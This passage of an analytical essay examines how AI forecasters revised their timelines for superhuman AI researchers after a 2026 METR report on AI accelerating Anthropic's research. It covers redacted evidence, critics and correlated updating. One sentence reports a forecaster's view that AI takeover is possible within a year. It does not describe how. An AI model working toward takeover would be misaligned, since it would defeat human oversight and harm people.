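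The six writers mostly concluded that their model was wrong instead. That's reasonable, since nobody should trust a forecasting model completely, and the 4% came from the model rather than their considered opinion. But one of their new dates, a median of February 2027 for a SAR, depends heavily on METR being right. They got it by running the old model many times and keeping only the runs with a 1.7-times speed-up in November. Those runs were rare and extreme, and the model that produced them had just failed. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They hadn't settled on why the model went wrong.

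The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's choices. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made it about 1.7 times as fast. When METR included other companies' models, it got an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9, which lowers AI's contribution to about 1.3 by the same calculation. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

### Critics of the November revisions

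Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that most of the evidence it found most informative had been removed. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. The April 2022 alarm had a similar problem, since its writer also withheld the main reasons for it, but METR is an independent evaluator whose method people can at least partly inspect.

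Part of what changed outsiders' estimates in November was something Anthropic insiders had known in August, when AI Futures Project made its much smaller revision. That month, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

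In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought outsiders should have known too, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before the report. He made only a minor revision and argued that anyone making a major one had made a mistake earlier. That's a little harsh, because a company benefits when people think its AI is improving fast, so the same claim is better evidence when an outside evaluator makes it.

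He also explained that people could have missed the acceleration because public models showed one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. Wiblin had interpreted the progress that way in July, and suggested that Anthropic had simply trained a very large model sooner than usual. Todd had considered a similar explanation in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Mowshowitz argued that this explanation no longer fitted once Anthropic's unreleased models were included.

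In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argued that METR's report on whether AI was automating AI research shouldn't persuade most people with long timelines to shorten them. Most of them doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything, because other fields may lack the necessary data. The report contains no evidence about that step. Tadepalli had first written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, then decided that people were updating too quickly. He also thought that more computing power for experiments, as opposed to training, was a likely cause of the acceleration.

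METR soon published evidence on both sides. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon work on November 20 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

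### Many revisions, one report

Many others reacted as AI Futures Project did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions from the two weeks after the report. Christiano, who had said one to four years in March, now thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. Patel, who had long doubted AI's usefulness, expected superintelligence by 2030. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that the report, taken at face value, made a strong case for shorter timelines because it showed AI speeding up research much more than he had expected.

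These people all drew on the same investigation, so they are not separate confirmations that AGI is near. If METR has misread Anthropic's data, they have all moved too far. They also talk to each other. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her post, which came out four days before the AI Futures Project revision.

Unlike the opinions that start a cascade, the report was based on evidence that almost nobody outside Anthropic had seen. Two people who have never met should both shorten their timelines after reading it, and their dates should move closer together if they had disagreed mainly about how much AI was speeding up research. In August, the median AC dates of Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland were spread over 26 months. In November, all three expected the harder SAR milestone in 2027. They could have converged because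 of the shared evidence, or because they shared a model and spent a week writing together.

The size of each person's change doesn't separate the two explanations either. Mowshowitz moved little and Lifland moved a lot, which could be because Mowshowitz expected the result and Lifland didn't. It could also be because everyone was drifting towards the community's short timelines and Mowshowitz already had one. Publicity doesn't separate the explanations either, since AP (2026) reported the finding the day it came out, which made the most informative result of the autumn also one of the most discussed.

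A correction from METR would reveal more. If METR later put the speed-up at 1.3 instead of 2, people who had shortened their timelines because of the report should lengthen them again, and those who had worked through its implications should be able to say by how much.
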